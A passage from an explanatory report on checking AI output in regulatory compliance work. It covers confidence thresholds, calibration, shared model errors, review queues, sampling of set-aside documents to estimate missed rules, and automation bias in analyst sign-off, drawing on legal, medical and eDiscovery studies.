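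Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. The second model removed 9.0 wrong citations per 100 items and added 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so using it is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs at least slightly more than an unnecessary review. When Demir assumed that a wrong citation costs ten times as much as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half of the items to people and left wrong citations in about 2% of items or fewer. In the mapping example, an error costs fifty times as much as a review.

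The test covered one task, in American case law, with a single prompt for each kind of model. Most of the models were inexpensive, and the generative ones ran with little or no reasoning, so a stronger model with time to reason might recognise more often that a holding is missing. A firm can test its own software by deleting the known controls for some duties from a copy of the catalogue and counting how often the software reports a gap.

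### When models agree on a wrong answer

In the remaining 9.4% of wrong citations, both models chose the same wrong holding, so the second model repeated about half of Gemini's errors.

Models share errors in other legal tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of the models that got it wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly because weak models also had a vote. All 15 models missed the same five questions, and at least one model was right on each of the others (98.4%). In two of the five, the correct option was "both" or "none".

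Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same errors as each other.

A single model can also repeat a mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered each of a set of very hard science questions 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 40 of the 50 answers matched, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller test included 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

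These questions are harder than most compliance work, and Ding notes that some of the official answers may be wrong. When models disagree, there is still good reason to send the case to an analyst, but their agreement is a weak reason to skip the review.

### Scores from inside a model, and combined scores

Researchers have also looked for signs of error in a model's internal calculations. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) asked small open models to predict the outcomes of court cases. They recorded the numbers inside each model as it produced the first word of its answer, then trained a much smaller program to predict from those numbers whether the answer was right. In most tests, the program's AUROC was above 0.85.

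A Llama model was right on 54.8% of Indian Supreme Court bail appeals, barely better than guessing. When a detector screened its answers, the model answered only 43% of the cases but got 84.5% of those right. The detector held back 85% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones.

Of the accepted answers, 15.5% were still wrong, which is far too many for a mapping that needs 97% accuracy. The method also requires labelled cases and access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial models don't provide. Because each case had only two possible outcomes, the detector may partly have learned to predict the outcome itself. If so, its success is weaker evidence that a model's internal numbers reveal its uncertainty.

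Combining several measures of uncertainty into one score can make the scores less accurate than using a single measure. Saka (2026), who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested this on cases from the European Court of Human Rights in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated how strongly each paragraph of a case pointed to a violation, and standard formulas then combined the estimates. For Claude, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.16 to 0.46. GPT-5.5 ended up at the same level.

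The formulas used a starting probability of about 90%, the share of training cases that ended in a violation, whereas Saka's sample had equal numbers of both outcomes. In one case that did end in a violation, the nine paragraph scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.97. Their plain average of 0.79 was much better than the formula's combined probability of 0.12, which was so low because the formula counted any paragraph score below about 0.90 as evidence against a violation.

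Saka then corrected the scores and set a separate threshold for each outcome. On 1,000 cases, this version decided 14% without a person and was right on 96.8% of them, while an uncorrected version decided 29% and was right on 85.9%. The scores came from a simple word-count model because the language models had read only 200 of the cases. Careful thresholds can make even a crude model fairly safe, though 86% of the cases still need a person.

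*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports a much better result from medicine. Li trained a small model to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. Its ECE was 0.017. Of the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong, and the published accuracy implies that about a quarter of the rest were wrong. A threshold works well with scores like these because most of the errors are in the 20% of answers that people would check.

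The model had learned from 5,279 labelled questions, each with an answer in the report. Deciding whether a sentence states a duty is closer to this task than predicting a judgment is, so firms can reasonably hope for good scores on it if they label enough examples.

### Comparing layouts for 1,000 mappings

The 1,000 mappings in the calibration table can be used to compare different layouts. The 600 with high scores include 12 errors (2%), and the 400 with lower scores include 80 (20%). Suppose again that a reviewer catches 65% of errors, a review costs €60 and a remaining error costs €3,000.

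| Layout | Reviews | Errors left | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 92 | €0 | €276,000 | €276,000 |
| Review low scores | 400 | 40 | €24,000 | €120,000 | €144,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 32 | €60,000 | €96,600 | €156,600 |
| Two independent readers on low scores | 800 | 22 | €48,000 | €65,400 | €113,400 |

Reviewing the low-scoring mappings removes more than half of the errors. Extending the review to the other 600 mappings would cost another €36,000 and catch only about eight more errors, saving €23,400. Under the threshold formula, these mappings also don't need review, because 98% of them are right and the threshold is 97%.

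A second reader for the mappings with low scores is a better use of the money. After the first reading, 28 of the 400 mappings are still wrong, so 93% are right, which is below the threshold. The second reader catches 18 of those errors for €24,000. A third reader would not be worth the cost, because nearly 98% of the mappings would already be right.

This assumes that the second reader is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. If both readers make the same mistakes, the second reader catches nothing, and the firm pays for 800 reviews and still has 40 errors. That would cost €168,000, more than reviewing everything once. The second reading pays for itself only if the second reader catches at least 8 of the 28 remaining errors.

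Two analysts with the same training may well fall short of that, especially if the second can see the first one's answer. The person who runs the control may therefore be a better second reader.

### Cases that need review whatever their score

Some decisions are so consequential that a person should review them however high the confidence score is, partly because a firm can't verify how accurate decisions are above a very high threshold. To show with 95% confidence that exemption decisions accepted without review are right more than 99.8% of the time, a firm would need about 1,600 labelled examples with no errors. Few firms make that many exemption decisions in total.

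Another reason is that the formula uses average costs. An error that could make a bank lose its licence matters more than thousands of small errors with the same total expected cost, because the bank can't recover from it. The formula also treats errors as separate, but one wrong decision about scope can remove every duty in a regulation.

A firm can list such cases and send them to a person whatever their score. The list might include any "out of scope" or "exempt" decision about a whole regulation, any duty with a deadline in the next few weeks, and any duty for which the software found no control. Guo and colleagues used such a rule when they sent all documents on the bank capital standards to an analyst.

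### Scores that shift

A threshold applies only to the system the firm set it on. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set that Kim and Kang tested, changing the text before the answers changed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower calibration error. A vendor who tidies up a prompt can therefore change what a score of 0.97 means, even if the answers stay the same.

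Replacing the model carries the same risk. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models when ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, but its Brier score of 0.367 was the worst of the group, which included Google's previous generation. A firm that switched to it and kept the old threshold could have accepted many more wrong answers without seeing any change in its review queue.

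Language can also affect how well confidence scores are calibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on exam questions in English. In African languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability. A bank that reads rules in several languages should check the calibration of its scores in each one.

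Falling scores are easier to notice than inflated ones, because more cases then go to analysts. To catch inflated scores, a firm can track the share of cases above the threshold and have analysts check a random sample of those cases every month. Rerunning the test set after a change of model can also show whether the scores have shifted.

### Thresholds without labelled data

Without labelled cases, a firm can't tell whether its threshold is too high or too low. For Gupta's simple classifier, a threshold of 0.80 was too high and did worse than 0.60. Many firms will be tempted to accept the vendor's default or choose a number that sounds strict.

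Checking a threshold of 0.97 takes fewer cases than checking one of 0.998. If about 100 randomly chosen mappings with a score of 0.97 contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of mappings at that score are wrong. If one mapping in the sample is wrong, the firm needs a total of about 160, with no other errors, to reach the same conclusion. The firm should choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

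Rare answers are the hardest to check. Only about a tenth of the 1,000 cases Saka used ended without a violation. In 46% of random trials, the error rate for that outcome exceeded the limit the threshold was meant to guarantee. In control mapping, the rare answer may be "no control covers this duty", so a firm may have to seek out examples of known gaps.

### Queues longer than the staff can read

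A threshold can be right in theory and still send people more work than they can do. Suppose each review takes an hour and 400 mappings a month fall below the threshold. Three analysts with 125 hours each per month can review 375, so the backlog grows by 25 a month and reaches 300 after a year.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the basic condition that cases must arrive more slowly than the reviewers together can finish them. Waits grow long well before that limit. In the standard model of one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is four times the length of an average review when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times at 95%. Regulators often publish in bursts, which makes waits even longer.

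Delay adds to the cost of a review. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a waiting cost to the reviewer's fee, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) shows that the decision to send a case to an expert should account for the queue whenever cases pile up. If waiting adds €40 to each €60 review, the threshold for mappings falls from 0.97 to about 0.95.

Busy reviewers may also catch fewer errors. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a model in which congestion makes reviewers skip more drafts and spend less time on the rest. If the catch rate on the 400 low-scoring mappings dropped from 65% to 40%, 60 errors would remain instead of 40, but the firm's records would still show an analyst had reviewed all 400.

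One remedy is to let the software automatically accept more errors until the staff can handle the queue, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* proposes. In compliance work, a manager should make that choice after weighing the expected number of extra errors against the cost of hiring another analyst.

When the staff can't review every case below the threshold, they should start with the cases where review prevents the most expected cost per euro spent, rather than those with the lowest scores. Using the figures above, reviewing an exemption with a score of 0.99 costs €300 and saves an expected €1,600, or about €5.30 per euro. Reviewing a mapping with a score of 0.90 costs €60 and saves an expected €195, or €3.25 per euro, so the exemption should come first despite its higher score. Neither the threshold nor this ranking covers publications in the set-aside pile, because they never produce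 a mapping to score.

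## Checking the documents that were set aside without review

Koniaris and colleagues' proposed workflow for finding reporting duties has the same gap. Their software provisionally accepts duties with high confidence scores and sends those with low scores to an expert. A duty that the model never proposed has no score, so nobody sees it. The researchers acknowledge that some duties will go undetected, but argue that finding most of them automatically is still a big improvement on manual work. That is reasonable for their purpose of helping the EU measure and reduce its reporting burden, but for a firm, missing one duty can mean a breach.

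Someone has to read part of the set-aside pile to find the relevant documents the AI missed, because checking the flagged ones more carefully won't reveal them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two hypothetical firms with identical flagged documents, all of which analysts have labelled. At one firm nothing in the set-aside pile is relevant, and at the other everything is. Both firms have the same records, so no calculation from those records can tell them apart.

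### Sampling the set-aside pile

The elusion rate is the share of set-aside documents that are relevant. In the example of a firm that receives 10,000 publications a year, the filter set aside 9,140, of which 20 were relevant, so the elusion rate was 0.22%. The firm doesn't know this figure, but it can estimate it by having an analyst read a random sample of the set-aside publications, which lawyers call elusion sampling.

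A sample of 300 publications takes about 15 hours to read at three minutes each, and in this example it would contain none of the 20 misses about half the time. But even a sample with no misses lets the firm put a limit on the elusion rate. If 1% of the pile were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant publications in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so after such a sample the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. More generally, if a random sample of n items contains no misses, the true rate is probably below 3/n (the rule of three).

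One per cent of 9,140 is 91 publications. Since the system found 380 relevant ones, its recall could be as low as 380/471, or 81%. The table gives the same calculation for other results, using exact limits where the sample contains misses:

| Sample size | Misses in the sample | Highest plausible elusion rate | Misses in the whole pile | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 91 | 81% |
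| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 144 | 73% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.2% | 18 | 95% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 0.5% | 47 | 89% |

In the example, the last row is the most likely result of a 1,500-item sample. A filter that misses 20 publications a year would produce a clean sample that size only about 3% of the time. A firm that requires a clean sample of 1,500 would therefore almost always reject a filter with 95% recall.

No sampling scheme avoids the need to read a lot. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, even when the pile contains no misses, the firm's reading must grow in proportion to the size of the pile and in inverse proportion to the number of misses it wants to rule out. With simple random sampling, ruling out 20 or more misses among 9,140 publications requires a sample of about 1,270 with no misses, and ruling out 10 or more requires nearly twice that.

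Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from litigation, where each side has to search its files for documents relevant to the case. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells software for these searches. In the example, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones. Reviewers sample 1,500 of the 491,500 documents set aside and find 10 that are relevant, an elusion rate of only 0.67%. But 0.67% of 491,500 is about 3,290 documents, so estimated recall is only 67%, and it could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. That range is calculated as if the total of 10,000 were certain, although it is an estimate too.

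Compliance teams should therefore be careful about adopting limits from court cases. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes a July 2026 order in a California lawsuit that caps the elusion rate of AI review at 3%. If 30% of the documents in a case are relevant, meeting that cap requires recall of about 93%. In the regulatory example, only 4% are relevant, so a filter could miss 280 of the 400 relevant publications and still meet the cap.

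The same order sets the sample size to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), that takes 2,399 documents, and the field developed "an odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that choosing samples by margin of error makes recall estimates seem more precise than they are. In the regulatory pile, 2% is 183 publications, nearly half as many as the system found. It is clearer to decide how many misses the firm could tolerate and work out the sample size from that.

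All these limits assume that the analyst recognises every relevant publication in the sample. If the analyst recognises only 80% of them, the firm must divide the highest plausible rate by 0.8. Even if the analyst finds nothing relevant in a sample of 300, there could then be up to 114 misses, and recall could be as low as 77%. An analyst who has just read 200 irrelevant notices in a row may well miss more than usual, so it helps to mix in some publications the firm knows are relevant and count how many the analyst picks out.

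Elusion sampling also works on sentences that an extraction model leaves unflagged, where it can take much less reading. In tests by Koniaris and colleagues, Legal-BERT left 513 sentences unflagged, of which 16 contained duties, an elusion rate of 3.1%. A random sample of 100 of those sentences would include about three missed duties. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary legal text, where duties are rarer.

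### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

If the filter gives each publication a relevance score, most of its misses will probably score just below the cut-off for flagging. Suppose that 1,140 of the 9,140 publications are in that band and contain 15 of the 20 misses, while the other 8,000 contain five. An analyst who read a simple random sample of 1,500 would find about three misses. By reading 700 publications from the band and 800 from the rest, the analyst would find nine or ten with the same amount of work. The firm could then act on those rules and learn more about why the filter rejected them.

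The firm has to scale up the misses in each band separately. Nine misses among the 700 publications checked in the upper band imply about 15 in the whole band, and one miss among the 800 checked in the lower band implies 10, for a total of 25. Applying the combined rate of ten misses in 1,500 to both bands would give an estimate of 61, about three times the true number.

Reading only the upper band would miss the rules that the filter confidently got wrong, which are in the lower band. The lower band also accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty, since 30 misses could remain among 8,000 publications even if a sample of 800 contained none. If the software provides no scores, the firm can divide the pile by regulator or document type and sample more from the groups where it expects errors, such as amendments that the software labelled cosmetic.

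### Comparing two independent sources

Another check compares the system's results with a list that somebody else made. Suppose a law firm's bulletin lists 200 publications from the year that concern the company using the system, and the system found 190 of them. If the bulletin is a fair sample of the relevant publications, the system's recall is 190/200, or 95%. If the system found 380 relevant publications in total, there should be about 380/0.95, or 400, relevant publications in all.

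estimated total = (found by the system × found by the bulletin) / found by both = (380 × 200) / 190 = 400

The system and the bulletin together found 390 different publications, so both missed about ten others. This estimate is uncertain, because finding 190 out of 200 is consistent with recall anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

Biologists use this method, called mark and recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) applies it to literature reviews, where researchers need to know when they have found enough of the relevant papers to stop searching. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a version for several searchers, based on how many documents only one of them found, how many two found, and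 so on.

The calculation assumes that a publication the system missed is as likely to be in the bulletin as any other. In practice, both may miss the same things. Suppose there are 500 relevant publications, 400 of them prominent and 100 obscure, such as corrections to technical annexes. The system finds 380 of the prominent ones and the bulletin lists 200, with 190 in common, but neither includes any of the obscure ones. The formula then estimates a total of 400 relevant publications, which puts the system's recall at 95% when it is actually 76%.

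The formula suggests that only about one gap escaped both the system and the analysts in the four-month trial by Guo and colleagues. That estimate is too reassuring, because both compared the same rules with the same written policies.

The formula can also overstate the misses if the bulletin specialises in the kinds of rule that the filter handles badly, because the overlap will then be small. A good second source covers the firm's whole range of business and gets its information independently of the firm's regulatory feed. A bulletin from the company that supplies the feed would probably share its omissions. Audit findings and examiners' questions are better at revealing obscure rules, but they are too few to support an estimate.

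### What legal document review shows

Lawyers have been measuring what their searches miss for over forty years. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. Paralegals searched about 40,000 documents for them with IBM software that looked for chosen words. The lawyers kept asking for searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

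Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain missed documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Average recall over 40 requests was at most about 20%. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, so the lawyers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Recall was so low mainly because the searchers had to guess which words the documents would use. Current language models can recognise a topic in unfamiliar wording, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how they would perform. But like those lawyers, a compliance analyst who sees only the documents the filter flagged can't tell how many relevant ones it missed.

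A 2026 study by the American law firm Redgrave found that an elusion check can overstate recall. The study compared two reviews of 45,004 documents about the marketing of opioids. In one, software ranked the documents and a team of 24 people decided which were relevant. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team's elusion check, which sampled the documents set aside, indicated 100% recall, while an expert's review of a random sample of the whole collection indicated 64%.

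The human reviewers caused most of the loss. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the software had selected 97.2% of the documents the expert considered relevant, but the reviewers had marked many of them irrelevant. The check didn't catch those decisions. In the regulatory example, the elusion sample should also cover the 480 flagged publications that analysts close as false alarms, because otherwise no one will recheck a relevant publication that an analyst closed by mistake.

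The reviewers may have been right in some of their disagreements with the expert. He also rejected 61% of the documents they had marked relevant. Cameron notes that after reading an AI tool's reasons, the expert decided that ten documents he had marked irrelevant were relevant. If he was right to change his mind, he had originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. The elusion calculation therefore needs to allow for the reader's mistakes.

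The AI tool, which did the study's other review, found 88% of the documents that the expert had originally labeled relevant. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), tested the same product on 1,600 documents from a past legal matter. They report that it found 89% of the relevant documents and that 85% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Results from medicine and other sciences can be far worse. Researchers there screen thousands of papers to find the few that belong in a systematic review, a task much like filtering a regulatory feed. In *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), 46 of 54 classifications by language models missed more than half of the relevant papers. At least one small model did very badly on every collection, and newer models should do better. Still, the share of relevant papers found ranged from 0% to 86%, so a firm can't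 assume that its own filter is near the top of that range.

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues that low recall matters less than it seems, because the documents a search misses seldom contain a topic missing from those it found. Even at 50% recall, the paper puts the chance of a new topic among the missed documents at under 5%. This reasoning suits a lawsuit, where ten emails may discuss the same meeting, but it applies only partly to regulation. A regulator often announces a rule in a proposal, a press release and a final text, so a firm that catches one can find the others. But a short correction that changes a deadline may appear only once. A firm should therefore count missed rules as well as missed documents.

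### Publications that never reached the filter

Sampling the set-aside pile can't reveal a publication that never entered the system. Litigation has a similar problem when lawyers narrow a collection with keywords before the AI reads it, because a sample of the documents the AI rejected won't include any that the keywords removed. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case against LinkedIn in which the court allowed the company to narrow the collection with 25 search terms and refused to make it disclose its elusion estimates. The plaintiffs hadn't argued that the terms were too narrow.

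The July 2026 order described by eDiscovery Today deals with this more directly. It requires each side to disclose how it narrowed the collection before the AI review, which kinds of document the AI can't process, such as images and poor scans, and how it will review those. A compliance team can keep a similar record for its feeds, listing the authorities the firm monitors, the ones it has decided not to monitor and why, and the formats and languages the software can't read.

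To check the feeds, someone can pick a few regulators at random each quarter, list everything on their websites from one week, and look for each item in the system. This finds missing documents that an automatic alarm would not detect, for example when a regulator moves its guidance to a new page but leaves its press releases where they were. To check the list of regulators itself, the firm needs an outside source, such as its licences, its lawyers in each country or a trade association. The second-source comparison also helps if the analyst records whether each missing item never arrived or was rejected by the filter or a person.

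An alarm for feeds that stop delivering documents works well for sources that publish often. If a regulator publishes five documents a week on average and they arrive at random, the probability of a week with none is less than 1%. For an authority that publishes about once a month, three months with no documents would happen by chance 5% of the time, so someone has to check its website. The filter may also reject a scanned notice as irrelevant because it has no machine-readable text, so documents with little or no machine-readable text should go to a person.

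An outdated profile causes a different kind of miss, because the filter correctly follows a wrong description of the firm. Suppose a bank starts holding cryptocurrency for customers in June but nobody updates its profile until September. An analyst who checks the elusion sample against the old profile will miss the same cryptocurrency rules that the filter missed. The business departments should give the analyst a current list of the firm's products, licences, countries and major suppliers to use instead.

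Updating the profile changes only how the filter sorts future publications. Rules on holding cryptocurrency that were published in the previous two years are still in the set-aside pile, where the filter correctly put them at the time. After each profile change, the firm should therefore rerun the filter on the pile with the updated profile. The pile doesn't contain older rules, so a lawyer needs to review the new business to identify any that apply.

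### How often to check, and when to stop automatic filing

Nobody seems to have published tested intervals for these checks. For a firm like the one in the example, this schedule would be a reasonable start:

| Check | How often | Result that requires action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for silent feeds and unreadable documents | Daily | Any alarm | Visit the source and read the document |
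| Feeds against regulators' websites | Quarterly, and when a website changes | Any missing document | Recover everything since the last successful check |
| Random sample of the set-aside pile | 125 publications a month | Two misses in a month, or one serious miss | Stop automatic filing |
| Comparison with a second source | Quarterly, about 50 publications | Six or more that the system missed | Stop automatic filing |
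| Profile of the firm | Yearly, and with every new product, country or licence | Any error | Correct the profile and filter the old pile again |

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what result will trigger repairs, which makes it harder to explain away a bad one. The trigger also has to allow for chance. With 95% recall, a monthly sample of 125 would include at least one miss in about one month out of four, so a single minor miss is a reason to look into the cause but not to stop the filter. Two or more misses would occur in only 3% of months. If recall fell to 80%, that would rise to about 30% of months, so a firm that waited for two misses would take three or four months on average to notice the drop.

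The second source detects such a drop much sooner. Every publication on its list is relevant, so each one tests the filter, whereas only about one in 457 set-aside publications is a miss. A comparison of 50 publications would reach the limit of six misses about 95% of the time if recall fell to 80%, but only 4% of the time if recall were 95%. The firm still needs the random sample, because only that sample can find the kinds of rule the bulletin never covers.

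A single miss should be enough to stop automatic filing if it is serious, such as a binding rule with a deadline in the next few months. If the cause is limited to one regulator or one type of document, the firm can stop automatic filing for that group only. The firm in this example could even stop it altogether, because the filter sets aside about 760 publications a month, which an analyst could read in 38 hours. A firm with ten times as many would need about three full-time analysts, so it should decide in advance who would read them.

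Before automatic filing resumes, the firm must test the repaired filter on a fresh sample, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make a condition of their guarantees. The old sample is no longer a fair test once someone has used it to improve the filter. The firm can combine its monthly samples only while the filter stays unchanged. Twelve monthly samples of 125 documents amount to 1,500, but if the vendor replaces the model in July, the count starts again.

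## Making analyst sign-off catch errors

Analysts can also miss errors in the documents that do reach them. At sign-off, an analyst confirms or corrects the machine's output, and the firm records the decision. Firms want analysts to find errors before anyone acts on them, and they want a named person to be responsible for the result, but a signature makes someone responsible even if that person has read nothing.

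A lawyer who signs a court filing is answerable for it, but the filing can still contain errors. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited cases that AI had invented, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. After learning that one filing cited a made-up case, he promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

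Approval can also leave responsibility unclear. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, 40% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions in advance. Yet 20% did not know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. An analyst with a long queue will check drafts less carefully if they usually turn out to be right. A missed error may go undiscovered for months, so the habit seems harmless.

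People who are trying hard also defer to machines. In an experiment that Scientific American describes, participants judged whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's opinions were random and the participants' first judgments were mostly right, but participants changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. They were not military professionals, but the researchers believe they took the task seriously.

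In regulatory work, an analyst might accept a draft that says 30 days where the rule says 90, or fail to look for a duty that the draft leaves out. In an extreme case in 2026, a drug manufacturer told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had not known about a legal requirement because its AI agent "never told" it, according to CAI's *Stewardship Over Automation*. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter Highlights Risks of Using AI in Drug Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the FDA allows manufacturers to use AI, but they remain responsible for knowing the rules.

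### Experiments with doctors and law students

No published experiment seems to have measured how well compliance staff catch known errors in AI drafts. The closest evidence comes from law schools and medicine.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong AI advice led pathologists to change a right answer. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. The new errors were about 7% of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right, so the pathologists must have accepted a higher share of its wrong advice.

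Pathologists did better in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and it led pathologists into an error in 12 of those 120. Overall, AI assistance improved their diagnoses more often than it made them worse. They may have done better because a specialist can check a diagnosis against visible features of the tissue, while a percentage estimated by eye is easier to doubt.

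People working with AI can do better than people working without it, but no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2025 trial by the same group, GPT-4 helped doctors make better decisions about patient care, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

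Human reviewers can also reverse a machine's correct decisions. In the Redgrave review of opioid documents, the software selected nearly all of the relevant documents, but reviewers then marked many of them irrelevant. A compliance team therefore needs to know how many errors its analysts introduce as well as how many they remove.

Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the most relevant legal experiment, which four University of Minnesota professors ran with about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The students had up to 75 minutes to summarize a legal rule from five sources on an unfamiliar topic, and half of them used AI. All of them then wrote a memo applying the rule to a client's case without AI, and had 20 minutes at the end to revise it with AI.

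Using AI improved the summaries by 50 to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the students who had used it also did better on the later task without it. But in the final revision, weak memos often improved while strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of that may be chance, because a memo with an unusually high first score tends to score lower the second time. Still, an analyst who has already read a rule correctly should be wary of changing that reading to match a draft.

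Simple remedies have had limited success. Scientific American reports that researchers at the Wharton School gave people immediate feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones. Both reduced deference to faulty AI but didn't eliminate it. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources badly and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its maths. Some said they trusted it with maths, and others blamed the time limit. A training course on the risks of AI is therefore unlikely to be enough.

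### What reaches courts and regulators

Damien Charlotin, a research fellow at the business school HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public tracker of AI errors in court. It mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The total grew from 1,352 in April 2026 to 2,203 in October, the figure Demir cites. That is about 425 new cases a quarter, slightly more than the 350 to 400 that Charlotin described as a plateau in the spring.

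In 933 matters, or 42%, a real authority was cited for a claim it did not support. A reviewer who only checks that a source exists before signing off would have approved all of those citations.

The tracker can't show how often checking fails, because it leaves out unnoticed errors and filings without errors. It also includes people who represented themselves and had no colleague to check their work. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a smaller British tracker that mixes suspected cases with confirmed ones.

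The output of professional AI tools still needs checking. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 US appeals court decision that found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. Demir notes that in October another federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

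Companies have sent similar errors to their regulators. *How to (not) use AI for GxP Inspection Responses* reports that the UK medicines regulator has received AI-written replies to its inspections citing guidance that doesn't exist or the wrong set of rules. One reply ran to more than 90 pages without fixing the problems inspectors had found. Another took the regulator over 20 hours to review and answer, instead of about four.

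### The survey of teams that skip checks

*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, November 2026) covers a finding that teams which skip checks are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. The finding comes from Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information, and from the same survey as the 40% figure that Wright reported. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision makers at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees. Among teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of the others.

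The survey can't establish that the missing checks caused the fines, although that headline implies they did. An understaffed team may skip checks and also be fined for missing filing deadlines. Some fines may concern events from before the company used AI. Companies in heavily regulated industries may get more fines and also automate more of their work.

The number of teams that skip checks also matters. If only 30 did and 11 of them reported a fine, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 56%.

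In the same survey, 56% of respondents said they had faced a negative outcome because of unverified or incorrect AI output. This links the harm to AI more directly, though it relies on the respondents' own view of what went wrong.

A firm can run a better test itself. It could randomly choose half of its low-risk drafts for a full check, have an expert later review a sample from both halves, and compare the errors that remain.

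### Designing the sign-off step

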